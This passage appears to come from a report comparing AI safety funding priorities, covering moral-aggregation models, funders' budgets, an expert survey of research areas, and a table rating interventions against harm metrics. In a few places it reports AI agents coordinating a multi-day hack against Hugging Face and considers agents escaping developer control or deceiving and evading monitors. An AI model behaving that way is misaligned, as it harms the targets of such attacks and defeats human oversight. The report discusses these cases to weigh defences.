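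An earlier model, Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool, shows how much the method can matter. It represents worldviews as delegates, with more seats for those a donor finds more plausible. The researchers filled the parliament using a 2019 survey of people involved in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources. About two-thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of some kind. They then chose among nine hypothetical projects:

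- Following the single most popular worldview strongly favoured work on global catastrophes.
- Averaging the scores funded shrimp welfare and AI projects.
- Ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare.
- Approval voting, in which delegates can support several options, spread the money across causes but gave little to standard health projects.
- Bargaining and separate budgets spread the money most widely.

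The projects and moral views were the same each time. Changing a factual assumption could matter just as much. In another test, with all worldviews equally represented, the researchers multiplied the assumed scale of one project, which would warn the public about existential threats, by ten. Averaging and bargaining then favoured the project, but approval voting still did not.

### What does the fund recommend?

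At launch, 46% of the money was to go to animal welfare, including 13% to the EA Animal Welfare Fund, according to commenters on Rethink Priorities' announcement. With the assumed budget, that would be $92 million and $26 million. Animal welfare gets a large share because some programmes help many animals cheaply and their results are easier to observe than those of catastrophe prevention. It doesn't get all the money, partly because its best opportunities run out sooner than those in global health.

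In November 2026 Rethink Priorities still described the animal share as relatively large, although the model had changed. It used six aggregation methods instead of nine, and donors could distinguish the chance that an effect fades over time from doubts about whether the effect is good at all. Each fund had its own multiplier for how AI might change its effectiveness, which replaced a general discount that cut the scores of funds outside AI safety by 40%.

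Marcus Davis, the head of Rethink Priorities, set that 40% after informally asking several people, including some at AI companies. He said raising it to 90% would give AI safety little extra money. It would also reduce total funding for work on global catastrophes, because the discount also applied to biosecurity and nuclear work.

In May his colleague Laura Duffy promised a detailed sensitivity analysis "soon", but in November Rethink Priorities was still preparing it. The organisation says that beliefs about animals' moral weight, risk, and our ignorance of the distant future affect the allocation at least as much as cost-effectiveness does. It also warns that small changes in how researchers divide the total risk of extinction between AI, pandemics and nuclear war can move large amounts of money. In *Cross-Cause Fund*, Rethink Priorities says it is less confident in the split between those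 three areas than in the rest of the allocation.

### What would a cautious donor fund?

In a 2023 study for Rethink Priorities, Duffy compared malaria nets and animal welfare campaigns with 12 hypothetical projects to reduce existential risk, each costing $100 million. She counted only the next few generations, a span of 120 to 180 years, so the very distant future couldn't determine the result.

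For a risk-neutral donor, existential risk work was about ten times as cost-effective as nets if $1 billion lowered the risk by 1.5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Lifland's estimate, which counted only present lives, implied a reduction of 3.3 basis points.

The table gives Duffy's results for three of her projects, in healthy life-years per $1,000 or their risk-adjusted equivalent. The last two columns are approximate because she published them as rounded logarithms.

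| Project | Chance of any effect | Chance that an effect is good | Risk-neutral value | Averse to failing or causing harm | Averse to an uncertain effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 188 | 2 | 160 |
| B | 90% | 55% | 200 | −60 | 130 |
| C | 20% | 55% | 806 | −500 | 200 |
| Malaria nets | – | – | 19 | 20 | 20 |

Projects A and B have almost the same expected value, but a donor who is even slightly averse to making no difference, or to causing harm, should reject B and prefer nets to A. Under another model of the same aversion, A ranks ahead of nets, but B is still harmful. A donor who counts any reduction in the probability of catastrophe as a success, whether or not a catastrophe would have happened, can still support all three. With stronger aversion to uncertain effects, the value of C falls to about −400, while A and B remain positive.

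Duffy also modelled donors who mainly want to avoid the worst states of the world. This attitude favours existential risk work, but malaria nets and cage-free hen campaigns remained competitive with several of the most plausible existential risk projects. All these results depend on guesses about how often a project backfires. An AI safety donor could pay more for evidence that a programme won't make matters worse than for a larger promised benefit.

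### When small chances don't add up

Some moral theories reject adding up everyone's benefits. Contractualism, as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed it, judges an act by whether it can be justified to each person it affects. In one of his cases, a technician is suffering painful electric shocks, and the only way to save him is to interrupt a World Cup final for millions of viewers. Contractualists would save him because no single viewer's complaint is as serious as his.

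Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author apply this theory to charity in an essay for Rethink Priorities. In their account, someone whose risk you can cut a lot has a stronger claim to your help than someone whose risk you can cut only slightly. Suppose Amy has a 50% chance of dying within an hour, 200 other people each have a 1% chance, and you can remove the danger either for her or for all of them. Helping the 200 prevents two expected deaths and helping Amy prevents half of one, but on this view you should probably help Amy.

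The same reasoning can put malaria nets ahead of existential risk work. For illustration, if $1 billion removes 1.5 basis points of extinction risk, removing one basis point costs about $670 million and avoids 800,000 expected deaths. At GiveWell's earlier figure of $4,500 per life, spending that $670 million on nets would save about 150,000 people. But if 100 million people received nets, each recipient's risk of death would fall by 0.15 percentage points, 15 times as much as anyone's would fall from the extinction work. Contractualism therefore seems to favour the nets, even though the extinction work prevents more expected deaths.

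The gap is smaller than in Amy's case, where her risk was 50 times as high as anyone else's. Some contractualists also let many slightly weaker claims outweigh a stronger one. Fischer and his co-author accept that AI safety would come first if the risk to people alive now were high enough and a donor could reduce it enough, but they doubt that most people hold such views. For contractualists, the size of humanity's future adds little to the case for AI safety, because any particular future person is very unlikely to exist.

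### Who chooses the weights?

The Cross-Cause Fund's credences are judgements, and with separate budgets, moving ten percentage points of credence from one worldview to another would move $20 million. One commenter noted that the default inputs gave 60% to consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, while his own credence was far lower and his preferred theory wasn't included. Another worried that the research team leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risks. Davis disputed that description but agreed that no organisation in effective altruism is unbiased on these questions. He argued that publishing the assumptions lets critics identify the ones they reject. That is an advantage over an unexplained decision, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are right.

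The model also simplifies moral theories that don't aim to maximise anything. In the Moral Parliament Tool, a follower of Kant gives full weight to humans and none to animals, cares only about justice and equity, and avoids risk. Those values can produce a score, but they can't represent a rule such as never lying to a regulator, even when the lie would do good. Rethink Priorities calls its versions of these theories proxies for what the theories recommend, and hasn't yet included virtue ethics.

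Another problem for AI safety funders is that the model scores whole funds. Rethink Priorities argues that donors should compare specific interventions, but says it can't yet assess many of them and relies on the funds to vet their own grants. The model includes only one AI safety fund, so a donor can learn from it how much to give to AI safety, but not which research or policy work to support. If that fund paid for both project A and project B from Duffy's study, its single score would not show the difference between them that matters most to a cautious donor.

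The underlying estimates also vary in quality. Duffy told a commenter on Rethink Priorities' first payout that the best available figures for cage-free campaigns measured the average value of past spending, not the value of an extra dollar. To allow for this, she cut one of the two estimates by 70%, a figure she called a rough guess. Rethink Priorities says many allocations close to its own are probably just as defensible.

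### What health agencies do instead

Health agencies usually set a reference case, a standard set of methods that every evaluation must follow, rather than combine rival worldviews in a formula. NICE's rules for calculating QALYs, described earlier, are an example. NICE's committees then discuss the result alongside evidence that the calculation leaves out. Analysts can also report several outcomes without adding them up, as COVID-19 vaccine modellers did with infections, deaths and life-years.

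A reference case makes studies comparable and stops analysts from choosing a metric after seeing which option it favours. It also gives one metric priority, and committees can make expensive exceptions, such as NICE's higher limits for very rare diseases. The Cross-Cause Fund's method shows more clearly how much influence each moral view has, but a committee can more easily consider a legal duty or a promise that has no natural score.

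An AI safety funder could adopt the same practice without settling every moral question. It might require every applicant to estimate expected deaths prevented over the next 30 years, using the same assumptions about AI progress, and to list separately the effects on incidents, healthy life-years, suffering and the long-term future. In the invented example, the pathogen safeguards would come first in the reference case, but the companion limits would save 2,100 more healthy life-years. The board would then have to explain in writing whether those life-years justify letting 98 more people die.

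## Which AI safety interventions rank well under most metrics?

The Cross-Cause Fund's first payout was about $700,000. The largest AI safety funders expect to give more than 2,000 times as much in 2026, and most describe their aims in words instead of with a harm metric. Their priorities still depend on how they weigh different harms, and some kinds of safety work rank well under many more weightings than others.

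### Where the money and staff go

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), published by the online funding platform Manifund, lists 13 funders that expected to give about $1.85 billion in total in 2026. This total includes some money twice because the funders also give to one another. The figures for 2025 add up to about $570 million. The table shows the six largest funders.

| Funder | Expected giving in 2026 | Stated aims |
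|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | Reducing catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | Biological and cyber defences, model safety, AI's effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | Advising large donors, and running funds for advanced AI and nuclear policy |
| Macroscopic | Up to $100 million | Preventing misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems (also animal welfare) |
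| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | Safety and governance in Europe and Asia |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | Long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life |

More than half of the total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says that the funder's commitments to technical AI safety, security and training new people for the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to a new organisation for alignment research. It had also committed more than $150 million to biosecurity by September 2026. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance is for projects that reduce catastrophic risks.

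Smaller funders have similar priorities. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that the Survival and Flourishing Fund granted about $34 million in 2025, with 86% going to AI and 7% to biosecurity. Work to protect chatbot users has much less visible support. The OpenAI Foundation includes young people among its priorities, but by November 2026 it had not published a list of its AI grants.

The British government spends more evenly across threats. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a package to support AI companies and protect the country. Four security programmes receive two-thirds of the £621 million in itemised funding, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK Sets £165 Million AI Biosecurity Plan Ahead of Budget* (2026) reports that biosecurity is the largest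 single programme, at £165 million. Two cyber defence programmes together get £130 million, and the AI Security Institute, which tests powerful models before release, gets £120 million.

The UK government gave a partly economic reason for pledging more funding to guard against AI risks. It argued that Britain will benefit from AI only if infrastructure, public services and businesses can withstand attacks (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). A metric based on economic losses gives cyber defence more weight than a count of deaths would.

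AI companies publish less about how they divide their safety spending. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate for one week of research and development. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic warns that safety research often needs less computing power than training a model, so this share doesn't measure the whole effort. Olson (2026) argues in the opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that investment in safety staff is tiny compared with spending on more powerful systems.

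Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee them, and how companies allocate computing power. These figures measure activity, so we can't tell from them which safety work prevents the most harm.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. Its technical staff counts add up to 122 in interpretability (the study of how models work internally), 100 in evaluations, 21 in security and 15 in controlling or monitoring AI systems. No category covers biological misuse, chatbot users or AI welfare. The analysis puts each organisation in only one category, so all 40 safety staff it counts at Anthropic appear under interpretability. A commenter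 suggests the true total could be 50% to 100% higher.

### What researchers think is worth funding

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. Of the 515 people they invited, 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated only areas they knew about, and used a five-point scale to show how strongly they agreed with two statements:

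- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic impact.
- **Tractability:** another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. The table shows the top five areas and one that experts considered important but hard to improve with that budget. The last row's promise score uses the same formula.

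| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing whether models help with weapons of mass destruction | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Testing models' hacking abilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
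| Controlling access to AI systems | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |

The definition of severe harm probably favoured work against deadly threats. It equates a $10 billion loss with 100 deaths, or $100 million per death, which is five times the figure implied by California's law. At the US transport department's value of a statistical life, a $10 billion loss is as bad as about 700 deaths, so financial harm has to be about seven times as bad as lethal harm to count as severe.

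Like California's threshold, the definition doesn't count distress, discrimination or loss of privacy in themselves, and it treats a disaster that kills 101 people the same as human extinction. Unlike the law, it doesn't specify whether the harm must come from a single event, so respondents could disagree about whether to include hundreds of separate deaths linked to chatbots. Respondents might rank privacy research higher if asked about wellbeing, and research on AI takeover higher if asked only about extinction.

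The budget and deadline in the second statement also affected the ranking. O'Brien and colleagues identify eight areas, including protecting models from theft and understanding how they reason, that are very important but probably need more than $10 million or two years. They recommend larger programmes for these areas.

Small changes in the scores can change the exact order. Only three people rated the importance of predicting new abilities, and if one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, that area would have fallen from first to third. Multiplying the scores also makes the order depend on how the scale is numbered, as it does in risk matrices. If 1 had been the best score and 5 the worst, research on how language models reason would have moved from 12th to fifth among the 15 areas on the published list. That area's tractability score is 3.5, below the minimum of 4 that O'Brien and colleagues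 say they required.

The survey describes its results as directional. It gives better evidence for a broad group of priorities than for any area's exact rank, since six of the top ten areas involve evaluating dangerous capabilities. It covered only technical research, so it can't show how these areas compare with incident-reporting laws or limits on political power.

### Eight interventions, five metrics

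The ratings in the next table are reasoned judgements, not measurements. Each cell is an estimate of how much of a harm an intervention could prevent compared with the others, assuming they all cost the same and work as intended. The wellbeing column covers only people who survive, because the next column covers years lost to death. "Unclear" means that reasonable assumptions could support either a high or a low rating.

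| Intervention | Incidents | Expected deaths | Wellbeing | Life-years of people alive today | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Low: malicious people caused 57% of recorded incidents in 2025 | High: a takeover could kill billions | Unclear: reliable assistants help people, but by an unknown amount | High: people could lose decades each if the danger is near | High: a takeover could be permanent |
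| Monitoring of deployed models | High: can catch both misuse and malfunctions | High: could stop an attack before anyone dies | Unclear: can find users in crisis, but reduces privacy | High: for the same reason as deaths | Unclear: a very capable AI might evade it |
| Safeguards against biological misuse | Low: hardly any recorded cases | High: one pandemic could kill millions | High: survivors would face illness, grief and isolation | High: a pandemic could kill people of all ages | Unclear: survivors might rebuild |
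| Cyber defence | High: 23 of 257 recent incidents involve AI agents or cybersecurity | Unclear: attacks on hospitals can kill, but the toll is hard to estimate | High: one breach can affect millions | Unclear: for the same reason as deaths | High: makes powerful models harder to steal |
| Incident reporting | Unclear: prevents repeats, but raises the recorded count | Unclear: helps most if small accidents come before large ones | Unclear: depends on who acts on the reports | Unclear: for the same reason as deaths | Low: offers no second chance after a permanent disaster |
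| Protection of vulnerable chatbot users | High: 20 of 257 recent incidents | Low: the deaths occur one at a time | High: an estimated 4 million harmful responses to Americans in 2025 | Low: even young victims add few years to the total | Low: little effect on later generations |
| Limits on concentrated power | Low: coups are too rare to affect a count | Unclear: a coup could be bloodless, but repression kills | High: repression can affect whole countries | Unclear: for the same reason as deaths | High: AI could keep a dictatorship in power |
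| AI welfare work | Low: databases record harm by AI, not harm to it | Low: prevents no human deaths directly | Unclear: depends on whether AI systems can suffer | Low: counts only people | Unclear: most future minds may be digital, but early rights could be dangerous |

The ratings in the incident column rely on the incomplete records described earlier. Those in the deaths column rely mainly on expert judgement, such as the Delphi survey's estimate of a 21% chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by 2030. Those in the long-run column rely mostly on arguments about which disasters would be permanent.

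Monitoring can operate on a large scale. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring system checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. These figures don't measure how many of the blocked actions would have hurt anyone or how many dangerous actions the system missed.

### Broad bets and narrow ones

None of the eight interventions is rated high on every metric. Alignment research, monitoring, biological safeguards and cyber defence are each rated high on three, but only monitoring and cyber defence have no low ratings. Where the rating for one of those two is unclear, the other is rated high, so a funder who can't choose a metric could reasonably support both.

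Counting high ratings can mislead, however, because every intervention has the same rating for expected deaths as for life-years. A funder who counts both columns gives mortality double weight. With those columns merged, cyber defence rates high on three of four metrics, and the other three leading interventions rate high on only two. Cyber defence's high rating for long-run value also depends on difficult work. O'Brien and colleagues' respondents rated protecting models' internal data from theft 4.50 for importance but 3.25 for tractability. They rated preventing AI systems from copying themselves elsewhere 4.00 for importance and 2.75 for tractability.

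Incident reporting has no high ratings because reports prevent harm only when someone uses them. Its main benefit may be improving other decisions. Suppose a funder knows that one of two programmes would prevent 100 deaths and the other 20, but doesn't know which is which. Choosing at random would prevent 60 deaths on average. Reports that identified the better programme would raise that to 100, a gain of 40 that a direct comparison would not count.

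The rankings of other interventions depend heavily on the metric. AI welfare work can rank well only if the metric counts harm to AI systems or the quality of the distant future. Protecting chatbot users has a strong case if the metric counts incidents or wellbeing, but not if it counts deaths or long-run value. Limits on concentrated power rank highest when the metric counts freedom and the future.

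Some interventions might do harm, and a high rating for them describes only the possible benefit. Besides the risks of obedient AI systems and AI rights described earlier, alignment research can make AI more useful, which could encourage companies to release it sooner. One of O'Brien and colleagues' respondents worried that research on predicting new abilities could help developers create more dangerous ones. Other respondents supported monitoring AI agents but wanted it kept outside direct government control because it resembles surveillance.

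The table omits delaying advanced AI because the choice of metric can determine whether a delay helps at all, not just how much it helps.

### Do everyday harms and catastrophes have the same causes?

A funder could avoid some of these choices by addressing causes that everyday harms and catastrophes share, such as failures of AI agents. In 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated a hack lasting several days against Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Coefficient Giving mentions an independent investigation of the hack, conducted with help from the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. An incident database would classify the hack as a security breach, but a more capable system that escaped its developer's control in a similar way could cause a catastrophe.

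Better containment, monitoring and ways to shut agents down should make both outcomes less likely. Engineers can also test these measures on today's accidents, which provides evidence that isn't available for work aimed only at future systems. But a method that stops today's agents might fail against an agent that understands the monitor and tries to deceive it.

Even when two harms have the same cause, specialised programmes can be better than a shared one. In the earlier hypothetical example, $10 million spent on the fraud filter prevents 20,000 incidents and one death, while the same amount spent on pathogen safeguards prevents 100 deaths and almost no incidents. Suppose that $10 million spent on a shared programme, better monitoring, would prevent 8,000 incidents. A funder could prevent as many incidents by spending $4 million on the fraud filter, and could prevent about 60 deaths by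 spending the other $6 million on pathogen safeguards. Monitoring is therefore the better choice only if it also prevents more than about 60 deaths.

Many everyday harms also have different causes from the feared catastrophes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used the AI Incident Database to identify six ways AI leads to harm. It found that the risk of harm so far is only weakly related to how capable a model is, and that many incidents involve single-purpose systems. Changes to the model can fail to prevent harms that arise from how an organisation uses it or from poor human oversight.

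For example, better alignment of the most advanced models won't help someone whose loan application is rejected by a simple scoring system. That person needs an audit, a right to appeal, or an official who checks the decision. A regulator that hires specialists in advanced AI may have fewer people to inspect simple scoring systems. However, CSET's evidence comes from past harms, so it can't show that capability will remain a poor guide to future disasters.

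The two kinds of work can compete even when they use the same tool. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity each week and sends about 50 of the most urgent to human reviewers. Suppose a chatbot company could also review only 50 conversations a week. It could choose conversations with users in crisis, each with a one-in-100 chance of ending in a death, or conversations that might be part of a plan for a biological attack, each with a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a million deaths. In either case, a reviewer could prevent the deaths.

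| Use of 50 reviews | Expected incidents prevented | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Users in crisis | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Possible biological attacks | 0.00005 | 50 |

Reviewing the possible attacks prevents 100 times as many expected deaths, while reviewing users in crisis prevents 10,000 times as many incidents. The company would still benefit from building one monitoring system for both. Its managers would then need a metric to decide which harms the reviewers should look for first.

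### Which matters more, the metric or tractability?

Funders are also uncertain about how much each intervention can achieve. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, experts rated controlling access to AI systems as important as testing for deception, but it ranked far lower because of its low tractability. They agreed most about evaluation and monitoring and disagreed most about how to put safety mechanisms into practice, so the work that would prevent harm most directly may be the hardest to assess.

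We can use the earlier reversal formula to compare this uncertainty with the effect of a new metric. The next table assumes that the interventions' cost-effectiveness typically varies by a factor of ten. This factor and the others are illustrative, and the formula assumes that they are independent.

| What changes | Typical factor | Pairs of interventions that change order |
|---|---|---|
| Metric, from deaths to life-years | 2 | 9% |
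| Estimates of tractability | 10 | 25% |
| Both of the above | – | 26% |
| Metric, from incidents to deaths | 1,000 | 40% |
| Metric, from incidents to deaths, and estimates of tractability | – | 40% |

When tractability estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten, switching from deaths to life-years adds only about one percentage point to the share of intervention pairs that change order. A funder choosing between those two metrics would gain more from better evidence about what works than from settling which metric to use. When the choice is between incidents and deaths, the metric affects the order so much that errors in tractability add almost nothing to the share of pairs that change.

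Alignment research and biological safeguards have the same rating on three of the five metrics, including deaths and life-years. Lifland estimated the cost per life saved at $375 for AI risk and $1,000 for biological risk, so a threefold error in either estimate could reverse their order. Better evidence about tractability could settle which should come first for many people who disagree about metrics.

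Evidence is less likely to settle the choice between AI risk reduction and the hypothetical safeguards for chatbot users in crisis, which cost $500,000 per death prevented. If the metric is expected deaths, AI risk reduction comes first even if it costs 1,000 times as much as Lifland thought. If the metric is incidents, the crisis safeguards come first, because they prevent 2,000 incidents for $10 million, while completely eliminating the risk of an AI takeover would prevent only one.
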